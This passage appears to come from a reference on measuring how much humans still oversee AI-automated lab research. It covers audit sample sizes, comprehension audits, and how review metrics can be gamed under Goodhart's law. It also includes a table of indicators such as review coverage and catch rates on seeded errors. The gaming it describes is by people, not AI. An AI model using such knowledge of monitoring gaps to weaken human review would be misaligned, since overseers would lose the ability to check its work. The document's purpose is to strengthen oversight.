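Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. If auditors choose one at random, it passes with probability 1 − f. If they choose n at random, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Rearranging gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − P, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

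n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

With a failure rate of 25%, a 99% chance of detection requires ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01 audits, so the lab needs 17, the number Bodkin and colleagues give as a modest quarterly budget. The same formula gives the rest of their figures.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
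| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the size of the lab, as long as the lab has many more contributions than audits. This is a big advantage when agents multiply the amount of work. But the formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, the effective failure rate drops from 25% to 15% and the lab needs 29 audits. Auditing several contributions from the same team would also weaken the result, because a team that understands one piece of its work poorly may well understand the others poorly too.

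Seventeen audits can raise an alarm, but they are too few to measure the failure rate precisely. If all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). If one fails, the rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 29%. If the rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the expected number of failures per quarter would rise only from 1.7 to 3.4, which is easy to mistake for chance. To see a trend, a lab would do better to count the smaller gaps that auditors find in work that passes, since there should be more of them.

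### Objections to the audits

The audits' most serious weakness is that nobody has tried them. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and call their grading rules immature. They propose a trial with no binding penalties and want two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. The trial could show whether audits are affordable and grades are consistent. But if it found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions. Including some work that participants are known not to understand would help test the auditors, much as seeded errors help test reviewers.

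Researchers might also cram before an audit. Auditors should be able to make this harder by preparing unannounced, giving short notice and asking follow-up questions, and they can look for records showing that someone understood the work at the time. A capable AI tutor could still teach a researcher a lot in two days, which would spoil the measurement but leave the lab with someone who understands the code.

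Auditor independence looks harder to secure. An auditor who relies on a lab for money or access has a reason to pass that lab's teams, and an internal auditor may face pressure from managers before a release. Bodkin and colleagues propose having a separate board oversee the auditors, rotating auditors between teams, and ideally making audits mandatory, with the lab unable to choose who conducts them. These protections are sensible, but most don't exist yet. There are few leading labs and few organisations qualified to audit them, and those organisations mostly depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation.

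### What happens when a lab publishes a metric

When a number affects a company's reputation, staff have a reason to improve it even if the work doesn't improve. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose reviewers read half of all changes and catch 60% of the mistakes in those, or 30% of all mistakes. The lab then starts publishing the share of changes it reviews, and managers push that share up to 95% without hiring anyone. Reviewers start to skim, and their catch rate falls to 25%, so they catch only about 24% of all mistakes even though the published figure has nearly doubled.

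The other indicators can also be manipulated. Reviewers can raise the number of comments per change by pasting in a chatbot's remarks. A committee that wants to look independent can reject a weak proposal that nobody cared about. Seeded errors are harder to manipulate if outsiders keep them secret, although a lab could still warn its reviewers when a test is coming.

Companies may also distort the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that they will understate automation for fear of government intervention, though companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to overstate it.

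Publishing several measures together helps, because it is hard to improve coverage, minutes per item and catch rate all at once without reviewing better. Outside checks also help. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor its published metrics, and these evaluators could add measures of human review. Even if a lab's catch rate is confidential, evaluators could report that it had fallen by half. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it kept a similar right to disclose whether important findings depended on redacted material.

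### The indicators compared

The table lists the main indicators. "Not published" means that no public figure seems to exist. The numerical thresholds are this reference's own proposals, because neither Chan and colleagues nor Bodkin and colleagues set any for these measures. The thresholds are coarse because few labs will collect enough data to detect small changes. They compare each lab with its own figures from a year earlier, unless the table gives a fixed level.

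| Indicator | Latest public value | Favours shrinking | Favours nominal | Favours persisting | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Claude Code approves actions automatically by default; no full list published | A research step no longer needs approval | No change | No change, and few exceptions | Leads for shrinking; blind to nominal review |
| Review coverage | 69% of merged changes in public AI projects, second quarter of 2026; not published for labs' private code | Falls by 10 points or more | Stays within 5 points | Stays within 5 points | Moves with the change |
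| Review time per item | Not published | Steady for the items people still read | Falls by half or more, with no better tools | Falls by less than a quarter | Leads |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | 13.6% for paid testers shown a dangerous command; not published for lab researchers | Steady for the items people still read | Falls by half, or is below 20% | Stays above 50% | Leads |
| AI use in large decisions | Not published | Agents make some of these decisions alone | People adopt over 95% of AI recommendations unchanged and also miss seeded errors | People still amend or reject proposals for stated reasons | Lags, because the decisions are rare |
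| Defects by level of oversight | Not published | A growing share of defects comes from unreviewed work | Reviewed work has at least 90% as many defects as similar unreviewed work | Reviewed work has at most half as many | Lags by months or more |
| Failed comprehension audits | Not published; no trial yet | Failures are mostly in work that nobody reviewed | Over 25% of reviewed work fails | Under 10% of reviewed work fails | Leads defects, but follows the loss of attention |
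| Approval rate | 97% of Claude Code permission requests | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Neither, without a catch rate |
| Intervention rate | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, in the six months before September 2026 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Neither, without a catch rate |
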